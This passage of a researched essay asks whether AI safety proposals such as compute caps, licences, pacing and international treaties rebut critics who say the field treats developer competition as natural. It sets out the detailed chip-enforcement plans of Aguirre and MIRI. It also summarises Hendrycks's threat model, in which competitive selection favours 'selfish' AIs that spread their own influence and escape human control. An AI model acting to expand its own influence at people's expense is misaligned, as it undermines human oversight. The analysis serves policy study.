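# Whether structural AI safety proposals rebut the claim that the field treats competition as natural

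## What the dispute is about

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, including the loss of human control over them. Much of its writing concerns a race to build more capable systems. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend heavily to get ahead of their rivals, and people in the field worry that a company in a hurry will skimp on precautions. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, and one reason they give for a treaty is that, without one, competition between states could also lead to the neglect of safety.

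Critics charge that AI safety writers treat competition between developers as a fact of nature, rather than as something that laws, investors and the decisions of particular people created and sustain. Defenders answer that the field has proposed legal limits on the computing power that goes into a model, licences for developers, agreed slowdowns, and international laboratories that would take over the most advanced work. They argue that any of these would reorganise the industry, and that people do not usually plan to reorganise what they believe is fixed. The critics reply that such plans still assume that somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They add that the plans give control to experts and officials instead of letting the public choose what AI is for.

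Whether the defenders' answer works depends a good deal on what "treats competition as natural" means, and it can mean several things.

### Naturalizing a social arrangement

To naturalize a social arrangement is to treat it as something that happens by itself, when people made it and could have made it differently. A well-known case is the free market of nineteenth-century England, which its champions described as what remains when government stands aside. The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the state opened the road to the free market, and that administrators had to watch it constantly to keep it working freely. "There was nothing natural about laissez-faire", he wrote, in a passage that Hodgson quotes while criticising him in *The Muddled Mystique of Karl Polanyi*. In a longer excerpt, quoted in First Things' *Enforcing laissez-faire*, Polanyi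 adds that cotton, the leading free-trade industry of the period, owed its existence to protective tariffs, export bounties and indirect wage subsidies. The New York Review of Books summarises his view as being that market society could exist only because governments deliberately defined property rights and the terms of labour, trade and finance.

Critics of AI safety suspect that people who talk about "race dynamics" are presenting a political choice as a mere description. Polanyi's argument implies a similar criticism of anyone who defended a low wage by saying "that is how markets work". The critics use "naturalizing competition" to mean treating rivalry between AI developers as something that happens by itself, rather than as the result of laws, ownership, investment and decisions.

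Polanyi's example also shows how little follows just from finding that people made an arrangement. They may not be able to unmake it easily; people made languages and national borders, and both are very hard to change. Calling something natural also doesn't commit anyone to leaving it alone. Engineers think of rivers as natural and still dam them. Where competition comes from and whether anyone can change it are separate questions, and a good answer to one may not answer the other.

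### Where the charge comes from

Critics made similar arguments about Silicon Valley well before the present race began. In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron (1995) described a blend of cybernetics, free-market economics and counterculture libertarianism that they found in magazines such as *Wired*. They complained that its believers were "naturalising" a libertarian political philosophy and so closing off other futures. Their evidence was much like Polanyi's. The West Coast's high-tech industry had depended on defence contracts and other public money for decades, despite its talk of free enterprise. As a counterexample, they cited the French online network Minitel, which took off because the nationalised telephone company gave away the terminals.

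The essay was a polemic, and its research was thin. Barbrook told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and Cameron had been too busy setting up a master's course in London to do research in the San Francisco Bay Area, and had relied on books, magazines and the internet. Louis Rossetto, the founder of *Wired*, accused them of profound ignorance of how technology spreads. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023), in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, concede that parts of the essay exaggerate, but point to later historical and ethnographic studies that support much of its account. Barbrook thinks the ideology is now reproducing itself around AI.

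In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined a newer label, "TESCREAL", to criticize AI directly. DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists what the letters stand for: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. (DAIR is the research institute that Gebru founded.) These beliefs range from the hope of enhancing human bodies and minds with technology, through a movement for doing good by the most effective means, to the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily on decisions now. Barbrook and Cameron had already mocked a West Coast "Extropian cult" in 1995. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive for AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety to evade accountability.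 They treat AGI as a goal that some people chose and that others could reject.

Many people grouped under the TESCREAL label reject the grouping, and Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether it tells us anything at all. The label has limited bearing on the question of competition, because even a well-documented shared ancestry of ideas would not show what AI safety writers believe about rivalry between companies. The only evidence for that is what they write and propose.

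The older criticism is also hard to apply to AI safety because Barbrook and Cameron were writing about people who wanted government out of the way, while people who ask for licences and treaties want a great deal of government. If AI safety treats anything as natural, it would have to be the race to build AI or the machine that the race produces, and hardly the free market in Barbrook and Cameron's sense.

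### AGI, compute and the structural proposals

AGI is hard to define. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly contains a blunter test, under which AGI exists when AI can create $100 billion in profits. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites this test as a sign of the commercial logic at work. Software could earn a firm that sum and still fall well short of human ability across most work. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field.

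A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to fit a model to its data, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like this measure because models with more training compute have tended to be more capable, and because the chips used for training come from a small group of suppliers and can be physically counted by inspectors. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". But training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Its observed link with capability might not hold, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability, so any fixed threshold goes out of date.

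A structural proposal, as the term is used here, would change who may develop advanced AI, how much of it, how fast or under whose ownership. Teaching a chatbot to refuse questions about weapons is safety work, but it leaves the industry as it was. Four kinds of structural proposal matter most:

- A compute cap is a legal limit on training compute, or on the computing speed available to run a model. A cap forbids what lies above it, whereas many compute thresholds only trigger duties such as reporting or audits.
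- Licensing means that a developer may not train or release certain models without a regulator's permission. The regulator might base its decision on tests of what the model can do, on the company's security, or on both.
- A joint project is a single organisation, run by several states or companies, that takes over the most advanced development. One such plan, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would have sole charge of models above 10²⁴ FLOP.
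- Pacing slows frontier development, by agreement or by law, so that safety work can keep up. It does not stop development.

Some plans combine a joint laboratory with a ban. The draft treaty by the AI researcher Tolga Bilge, one of those that Scholefield and colleagues review, would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and prohibit everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty proposals in the review differ by a factor of ten thousand on where control should begin, with starting points from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

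### Three readings of the charge

The charge that AI safety treats competition as natural can mean that the field ignores where competition comes from (the origin reading), that it thinks competition cannot be changed (the permanence reading), or that it takes AGI, the goal of the competition, as given (the destination reading). The division and the names are this report's own, and each reading needs a different kind of evidence. Barbrook and Cameron made all three complaints about Silicon Valley in one short essay without separating them. They traced the industry to public money, attacked the belief in a "natural and inevitable triumph" of the high-tech market, and called for a debate about what kinds of computers and networks people wanted.

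To refute the origin reading, a defender needs writing from inside the field that explains the rivalry by its causes, such as which investors paid for it, what the law allowed, and why particular founders decided to enter. The argument in that writing must depend on the explanation. A passing mention of "incentives" is not enough, because incentives also have causes. Critics have in mind sentences like the remark by Scholefield and colleagues about competitive pressures between states, which names the pressures without giving a cause for them. Taken alone, the remark is weak evidence, because Scholefield and colleagues were surveying remedies, and writing about remedies for a problem does not deny that the problem has causes.

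Structural proposals are the right evidence against the permanence reading, as long as the people making them think they could happen. Some researchers in the same review think new agreements and institutions are infeasible in the near future, and they list geopolitical and economic competition among the obstacles. But they are making a forecast about the next few years, which doesn't require believing that rivalry can never change.

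The destination reading is harder to refute, because delay does not count against it. Someone who wants AGI in 2045 instead of 2030 has still taken AGI as given. Refuting it would take either proposals under which AGI might never arrive, because the public could decide against it and make the decision stick, or serious work on changing what AI is built to do, for whom and under whose ownership. Gebru and Torres, for example, urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible, instead of a system that is supposed to know everything. Bans with an exit clause are harder to classify. One draft convention would prohibit development above a certain level of risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". Those mechanisms might never become available, in which case the ban would be permanent in effect. But the wording makes safety the only condition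 for going ahead, and gives people no chance to choose something else.

All three readings also depend on what the critics mean by "the field." If they mean that every AI safety writer treats competition as natural, one counterexample refutes the claim, and it was never very interesting. If they mean that the field mostly does, a defender has to cite work that is central to the field, and a critic needs more evidence than a few careless sentences.

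Suppose ten companies are training frontier models, and AI safety researchers successfully campaign for a licensing law that leaves five of them in business. The permanence reading is then false of those researchers, who thought, correctly, that legislation could change the number of competitors. The origin reading could still be true of them, because they could have won the campaign without asking how there came to be ten companies or who funded them. The destination reading could also still be true, because the five licence holders are still trying to build AGI, perhaps with more money each than before.

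## The charge that AI safety treats competition as a fact of nature

Few critics who make this charge distinguish between where competition comes from, whether it is permanent, and where it leads. Several also begin with Silicon Valley and its executives rather than with safety researchers, which matters when weighing their claims because the two groups only partly overlap.

### Ruthless machines and ruthless companies

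Elon Musk once illustrated the danger of superintelligence with an AI assigned to pick strawberries. As it redesigns itself to pick more of them, it might decide that it should destroy civilization and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argued that this AI does what every tech start-up wishes it could do, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly. He thought superintelligence was such a vague idea that people could just as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems nobody else can follow. In his view, technologists imagine "no-holds-barred capitalism" because that is how they have behaved.

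Chiang argued that the strawberry machine and corporations both lack insight, meaning the ability to step back and ask whether their present course is a good idea. The people who run corporations presumably have some, but in his view capitalism wears it down because they are expected to accept the market's judgment of what is good in place of their own. He also named some of the rules that let this go on. The internet was almost unregulated, and people in technology had treated that as an axiom ever since John Perry Barlow's 1996 manifesto, in which he denied that governments had any jurisdiction over cyberspace. Google, Facebook and Amazon avoided antitrust scrutiny because they did not raise prices for consumers, and so did not meet the traditional criteria for a monopoly. Chiang complained that designing a "friendly" AI is more fun to think about than regulating an industry.

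Chiang makes the origin reading of the charge, saying that technologists took conduct that one kind of economy rewards and treated it as a property of intelligence itself. But the competitor he has in mind is the imaginary machine. He was not writing about a race between laboratories, and he told readers not to worry about Google's DeepMind at all. Applying his argument to that race requires assuming that people who expect any intelligent agent to compete without limit will expect the same of any AI company. That is plausible, but Chiang offers no evidence for it. His remedy also fits his diagnosis poorly, because he argues that capitalism erodes insight and then asks companies to show it.

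Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many people in AI safety read, replied the next month in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations resemble dangerous AI and said he would have gone further. Evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and none of them optimizes for the rest of what people value. But he rejected the inference that the fear of AI is baseless. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He also thought it reckless to diagnose a whole region of California with psychological projection, because anyone who looks for resemblances will find them.

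Some of Alexander's own commenters objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism, not AI. They were only half right, because Chiang does say that the fears, though probably genuine, need not reflect a real threat. Alexander's objection to that step is sound, but it doesn't address Chiang's account of where the fears come from, which is that people have mistaken the habits of their own industry for a law of nature. Whether they have done so is a separate question from whether superintelligence is dangerous.

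Alexander also argued that the worry about AI began with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that the tech community took an interest later. This is a fair reply to Chiang's story about billionaires and their demons, but it does not address the field's funding. Cremer and Kemp (2021) calculated in *Democratising Risk* that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation established by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given $196 million in grants for potential risks from AI. A $10 million donation from Musk had launched the Future of Life Institute. Such funding does not show that the recipients' beliefs are false, or even that donors shaped them, but it does make it reasonable to ask whether the field would look hard at how its patrons' industry came to be organised as it is.

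### A future with no alternative

In March 2023, with an AI race under way, Musk and others signed a letter calling for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI. In May, more than 350 executives and researchers signed a statement warning of extinction. In *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2023) read both as symptoms of an ideology he named "A.G.I.-ism", whose adherents regard AGI as inevitable and, if made safe, good for everyone. Morozov called this ideology a "bastard child" of neoliberalism, the doctrine that governments should leave as much as possible to markets, and tied it to Margaret Thatcher's slogan that there is no alternative.

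Morozov found three neoliberal habits of mind in the enthusiasm for AGI. The first is the belief that private companies do things better than public bodies. Uber offered implausibly cheap rides while investors covered its losses, then raised its prices once cities depended on it, and Morozov expected AGI firms to do the same to hospitals and welfare offices. The second is a preference for adapting to conditions over changing them, as when a Chicago venture paid passengers to avoid the rush hour on a subway line that needed public money. He saw the same preference in Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who worried about how fast "our institutions can adapt" to AI. Morozov asked why institutions should only adapt and not have plans of their own. The third is to rank efficiency above every other purpose, so that a history class with a handful of students counts as waste.

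Morozov's complaint about adaptation is close to the permanence reading, since someone who talks only of adjusting to AI has presumably given up on directing it. His main argument, though, is about the goal of building A.G.I., and it applies directly to structural proposals. He dismissed a proposed "Manhattan Project for A.I. Safety", a large public effort in place of scattered private ones, as "premised on the false idea that there's no alternative to A.G.I." If the aim is more intelligence in the world, he suggested, a government might spend the money on culture and education, because people think better with a library fellowship than with several jobs and no decent Wi-Fi.

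Morozov's evidence comes mostly from people with commercial interests. He quotes Altman, Bill Gates and the investor Marc Andreessen, and the Andreessen essay he cites attacks the whole idea of existential risk from AI. That essay is useful evidence about venture capital but not about AI safety. Morozov also mentions the moratorium letter in his opening but never returns to it. People who ask for even a six-month halt can hardly believe that development is unstoppable, although they may well believe that it should resume.

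Gebru and Torres have the same target in their 2024 paper on the TESCREAL ideologies in *First Monday*. They advise working on defined tasks because engineers can test a bridge or a speech recogniser only when it has a specified job and specified conditions of use. AGI has neither, so in their view nobody can properly test it for safety, and no responsible engineer could adopt "safe AGI" as a goal. If that is right, a safety researcher who works on making AGI safe has already conceded the most important decision, which is whether to build it. They explain much less about competition, since a shared belief in AGI does not account for why several companies are each trying to build it first.

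A more recent paper, Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), tries to show in detail how talk of inevitability works. It compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that examines what a text includes and leaves out, how its wording frames events, and how both relate to the writer's institutional position. He first reads each essay separately, then looks for what they have in common despite their different styles. He chose essays of the same genre, published within weeks of each other by rival firms, because rivals have a reason to sound different, so similarities between them are harder to attribute to one man's temperament.

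Barkett reports four shared moves. Both writers deny being prophets and then prophesy. Both admit risks without weakening their optimistic forecasts. Both make their companies seem necessary to the future they describe without mentioning competitors, revenue or investors. The fourth move, which matters most here, is "teleological naturalization", Barkett's term for presenting decisions by particular firms with particular investors as the next step of human history. Altman, for example, puts the Intelligence Age at the end of a series that begins with the Stone Age, and sums up years of disputed research and huge investment in the words "deep learning worked".

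This is the critics' most precise statement of the origin reading, and the silence about investors and rivals is good evidence for that reading. Other parts of the analysis are weaker. Barkett quotes the line "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will" to show that Altman treats AGI as a destination fixed in advance, but the inclusion of human will suggests that the outcome depends partly on people's choices. The passage he takes as Amodei's plainest statement of teleology is about democracy and the rule of law. Amodei thinks humanity was already heading towards them, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI would speed this up. The passage does not address whether AI itself was bound to arrive.

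Barkett also acknowledges that his method cannot show whether readers were persuaded, and that imitation or shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity. Two essays by chief executives are a small sample of a special kind of writing. Amodei's essay is somewhat relevant to the field because he leads a company that presents itself as safety-minded, but Barkett includes no text by an independent safety researcher for comparison.

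### Hazards that arrive by themselves

The version of the charge that comes closest to AI safety research is from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked in a closely related field. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when they published their criticism of existential risk studies, the academic field concerned with human extinction and comparable disasters. Much of their paper is about who gets to decide on such risks, and one section discusses where the risks come from.

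Cremer and Kemp describe a "techno-utopian approach" that they think dominates the field. Its adherents hold that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that people today have an overwhelming duty to prevent that. Cremer and Kemp write that these adherents often appear to assume that hazards "naturally and apolitically arise from inevitable and near-autonomous technological progress". They rarely examine what drives the production of risk, and pay less attention to politics and economics than to the dangerous object these produced, such as an engineered virus or an AGI.

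Cremer and Kemp distinguish several views that they think all lead people to stop considering whether to give a technology up. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, as they paraphrase it, states that if technological development does not cease, humanity will eventually obtain all important basic technological capabilities. Others hold that military and economic competition selects for technologies that give a strategic advantage, so somebody will almost certainly build them. Many effective altruists make the more modest claim that trying to control technology is a poor use of effort.

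The completion conjecture implies that AGI will be built unless technological development as a whole stops. It does not specify when technologies will be developed, in what order or by whom, and it does not mention competition. A world with one laboratory and no rivals would satisfy it, as would a world that took a thousand years. It therefore gives the permanence reading very little support. It is much better evidence for the destination reading, because it rules out a civilization that keeps inventing medicines and telescopes forever but chooses not to build AGI.

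As Cremer and Kemp describe Bostrom's definition of existential risk, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. On that definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, and so is a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technical progress. People who accept the definition have a reason to want technological maturity as well as to expect it. Cremer and Kemp say they cannot tell whether the belief at work is that control is infeasible or that progress must not stop.

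They dispute the supposed inevitability with two historical examples. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty prohibited the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. They add that early in the industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines, and that factory owners adopted steam because they could put the engines in cities, where there were many desperate people to hire.

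The steam engine is the better example for the origin reading, because historians can identify what caused the selection pressure. Weather modification is a selective refusal of the kind the completion conjecture leaves out, but it is very different from AI. The treaty bans only hostile uses, and armies were giving up a weapon of doubtful value, whereas AI already earns its developers a great deal of money. Cremer and Kemp make a stronger point about Bostrom's preferred policy, differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. They point out that nobody has properly explained why this should be easier than a ban. A government that can delay a dangerous technology until a safe one is ready also has the powers it needs to delay it for longer.

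The paper is limited evidence about the field. Cremer and Kemp call the techno-utopian approach they describe an "ideal type", a simplified picture that no single writer need match, which makes it hard to confirm or to refute with a counterexample. They cite three works for the claim that key texts consider stopping technology difficult, undesirable or impossible. They did not survey the literature to establish how rarely writers in the field examine the drivers of risk. They also wrote in 2021, before most current proposals for controlling AI development.

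### Moloch and natural selection

Two texts that AI safety writers wrote or embraced fit the charge better than anything the critics quote. One is Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He argues that societies keep doing things nearly everyone in them hates because of what he calls multipolar traps, in which each competitor can gain an edge by sacrificing something they all value. "Those who take it prosper," he writes of this opportunity. "Those who don't take it die out." His examples include arms races, capitalism, cancer and the US Congress.

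He explains the mechanism with a lake that holds a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farmer installs one, each earns $700. Then one farmer switches his filter off. He saves $300, and his waste lowers everyone's income by $1, so he makes $999 while his neighbours make $699. The neighbours notice and switch theirs off too, one after another, until the lake is as dirty as it was at the start.

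The essay gives some support to the origin reading, because Alexander treats capitalism and cancer as instances of one pattern and overlooks the differences in how they arose. The permanence reading fits less well, because he lists coordination, including coordination by governments, among the things that hold such traps in check. He doubts, however, that human institutions can do so forever, and he hopes for a lasting rescue by a superintelligence with human values. "If it's on our side," he writes, "it can kill Moloch dead." This fits the destination reading very closely, since Alexander both assumes that somebody will build superintelligence and needs it to end competition.

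The title of the other text, Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), nearly states the view that the charge attributes to the field. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement that Morozov opened with, and his paper applies evolutionary theory to the AI industry. Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many different models, copy features from the successful ones and drop the rest. He expects companies and armies under pressure from rivals to choose the systems that give them an edge, and to hand over more and more decisions to them. Over time, he argues, the systems that spread furthest will tend to be those that promote their own spread, whether or not anyone intended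 it.

Hendrycks restated the argument with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They call it "an unfortunate truth" that "AIs will simply be more fit than humans", and think people will probably build an ecosystem of competing AIs that may be hard to control. They define "selfish" traits as those that expand the influence of AIs at the expense of people, so an AI that helps engineers build a cleverer but less interpretable successor counts as selfish, even if everyone involved is pleased with the result.

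Hendrycks clearly describes competition, a social process, in the language of biology, but he does not treat it as permanent. Farmers have directed the evolution of cattle and wheat for thousands of years by deciding which ones breed, and Hendrycks proposes comparable control over AI through careful design of AI systems' goals, constraints on what they may do, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

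The charge holds up better on the origin reading. Hendrycks starts from competition and argues that it leads to selfish AI. He says much more about what rivalry between companies and armies will lead to than about what caused it. Each of his evolutionary conditions also depends on arrangements that people made. The variety of models depends on how many developers the law and the capital markets support. How quickly a successful feature spreads depends partly on patents, trade secrets and whether developers publish their work. Which models survive depends on who is buying. Changing those arrangements would change the selection pressure, which is fully compatible with Hendrycks's theory, but he mostly leaves it out.

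### Whether capitalism is the root

People in the field answer Chiang and Morozov by arguing that competitive traps appear wherever several parties want the same thing and cannot hold one another to an agreement, so replacing private companies would not remove the traps. The Soviet Union had no shareholders and still built nuclear and biological weapons in competition with the United States. It was not more careful, either. Anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. In China, the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities for reasons of security and national strength. Even under a communist world government, officials and scientists would compete for budgets and prestige.

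Alexander's readers made the same reply when they discussed Chiang. One commenter at Slate Star Codex found the comparison between corporations and AI insightful until he noticed "how much motivated reasoning you need before you can single out corporations". Ezra Klein, who is much more sympathetic to Chiang, made a milder version of the reply in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* (The New York Times, 2023). Klein wrote that governments have already used AI for frightening ends, and that there is also plenty to worry about when the state controls technology. He still thought Chiang had drawn attention to the right questions: how people will use AI and who will decide.

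The Soviet cases show that a dangerous race does not require capitalism, but not that capitalism has little to do with this one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all companies or parts of companies. Morozov notes that OpenAI had accepted billions from Microsoft and had considered raising another $100 billion, all of which investors would expect to earn back. There is also reason to think that companies will push harder than governments would. A firm that automates work keeps the savings, while most of the risk of catastrophe falls on other people. A government would gain growth and military strength from AGI, but it would also have to answer for unemployment and unrest. Defenders can concede that private ownership speeds up the race and still hold that the effect is too small to deserve much attention. The size of that effect is an empirical question that Chernobyl does not help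 to answer.

The reply has some force against the origin reading. It gives a cause for rivalry: developers' incentives, together with the lack of any way to enforce an agreement. If critics mean only that AI safety writers never ask why developers race, the reply shows that they are wrong.

Alexander's lake story leaves out how the competition arose. It begins with a thousand separately owned farms and no rule about waste. Suppose instead that one company owned them all. It would save $300,000 a month by switching off every filter but lose $1,000,000, so it would leave the filters on. The owner would be just as greedy, but the change in ownership would remove the trap. Farmers placed in the original conditions will pollute, but somebody created those conditions by dividing the lake into a thousand holdings and letting the holders dump waste in it. Formal models of AI races usually also begin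 with a given number of teams already competing.

Alexander could answer that the trap would come back one level up, among the owners of neighbouring lakes or the governments that license them, and sometimes it would. But ownership still matters on this lake, because changing it would have saved the fish. The "not only capitalism" reply is correct as evidence that traps are common, but when people use it as a reason not to ask who set up a particular contest and on what terms, it becomes an example of what the origin reading describes.

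Critics can make a similar mistake with the word "capitalism". CEPR (2023), the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, answered Morozov with the case of Moderna, which developed its Covid vaccine with public money. If the government had funded the work on the condition that the technology be open-source, with no patent monopolies or enforceable secrecy agreements, the contract would have been just as capitalist, and it would probably have produced cheaper vaccines and fewer Moderna billionaires. Morozov writes as if the market's demand for profit led to one kind of outcome, but the outcome depends a good deal on the contract. Chiang came closer to this level of detail when he blamed an antitrust standard based on consumer prices, because a legislature could change that standard without first deciding the future of capitalism.

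## The rebuttal from compute caps, licences and joint projects

Defenders of the field reply to Chiang, Morozov and the other critics that people who saw competition as a law of nature would not draft treaties to end it. People in the field have worked out how governments could ban the largest training runs, require developers to obtain licences, or replace the competing laboratories with a single joint project. One draft treaty specifies how many AI chips anyone may keep together before inspectors get involved.

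Proposing to end competition does not necessarily mean regarding it as unnatural, since people also set out to abolish natural things, such as smallpox. The plans still count against the claim that the field treats competition as permanent. Some also contain provisions that would work only if existing law is one of the reasons companies race, and those provisions bear on whether the field treats competition as natural in origin.

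### Caps on computing power

A company can often build a better model than its rivals by buying more chips and running them for longer. A compute cap would remove this way of competing, because the company could not lawfully spend its money on a training run larger than the cap allows.

One of the most detailed compute caps comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 moratorium letter. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023; present version March 2025) argues for "closing the gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general, and for building powerful tools instead. The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes capping the total computation behind anything a model produces at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed of any AI system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Roughly, the first cap limits how capable a model can become,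 and the second limits how much work it can do in a given time.

A cluster of chips running at exactly the speed limit would reach the training limit of 10²⁷ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 of them at full capacity. The largest training run Aguirre would allow is therefore roughly what one of the largest data centres of early 2025 could do in several months. A developer with a bigger cluster could lawfully finish sooner, because the speed limit applies to running models and not to training them.

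When Aguirre published his limit, it was higher than the training compute of any existing model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, later estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or half the limit. Epoch AI had also found that the training compute of leading models was growing four to five times a year, which means it doubled about every six months. If that trend held, a developer crossed the limit in early 2026. Outsiders can't easily check, because developers now disclose little about their training runs. Still, a government that adopted the cap today would probably have to stop companies from training models at a scale they had already reached.

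Any cap needs careful accounting, or companies will find ways round it. Suppose a company trains one model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then trains a second, smaller model on its output, using another 3 × 10²⁶. Each run is below the limit, but the accounting rules in the essay's *Appendixes* add the first model's computation to the second's. The second model therefore counts as 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is over the legal limit.

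Aguirre would enforce the limits mainly through the chips. Apple can already lock a stolen phone remotely, and he wants AI chips to have similar security features. A chip would perform a fixed amount of work and then need a new signed permission from a "governor", which by default would be the company that sold it. It would connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters. The governor could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to signed messages. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the station that sent the message. Very few companies would need to cooperate, because one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips.

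His example of how to get there starts with the American government asking companies to halt any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Within a year or so, developers would have to register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chip makers would have to add the controls to large clusters. The United States would then negotiate with China and any other country that can make advanced chips. They would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would receive readings directly from the chips. The agency could lower the limit as better algorithms achieved more with each operation, or raise it if that proved safe.

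The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data for review and use only techniques on an approved list. It would then need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

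The prohibition would begin below the level the industry has already reached. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so no government could take them back. The treaty would let people keep using these models but forbid training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

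The treaty would also require each country to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility within 120 days. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because of how long a cluster that size, which would escape inspection, would take to break the rules. On their fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, it would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring begins, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the level the treaty forbids. Large data centres would stay where they are, under inspection. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into one and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now, but governments would not have to take ownership of anything.

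That calculation assumes that algorithms don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years of such progress, 16 chips could train a model in about 81 days that would once have taken them two years, and before long an ordinary computer might be enough. The treaty would therefore also ban research on more capable general AI, which is its most contentious provision. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about this one. They think states could enforce the ban through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

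The ban on research would restrict a form of competition that Aguirre's cap allows. Under his plan, companies that could no longer outspend each other on training would still compete over algorithms, data and customers. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for limits set below existing levels. That treaty largely halted the race to build battleships, but it limited the size of cruisers and not their number, and the navies began competing to build cruisers up to the size limit. A cap on training compute might likewise intensify competition over whatever it does not cover. The defenders' main point still holds, because a rule that changes what companies compete over has changed the competition, but a cap alone would not abolish the race.

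For the origin reading, the most useful part of Aguirre's plan is its liability proposal. He wants developers of AI that is highly capable, highly autonomous and very general to be strictly liable for any harm it does, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Every company involved in making the system would share the liability, and executives could face personal penalties, including criminal ones in the worst cases. A developer could escape these rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or safe. Aguirre hopes that most companies would then wait to build AGI until they could make it trustworthy.

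He could expect that result only if companies build dangerous systems partly because the law now leaves much of the risk with the public. His proposal therefore depends on explaining competitive behaviour by one of its legal causes, though this explanation is narrow and leaves out the investors and founders who began the race. Scher and colleagues say less about why companies compete. They describe developers as stuck in a collective action problem and note Musk's belief that the race would go on without him, but their treaty would work the same way whatever had started the race.

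### Licences and the power to stop a model

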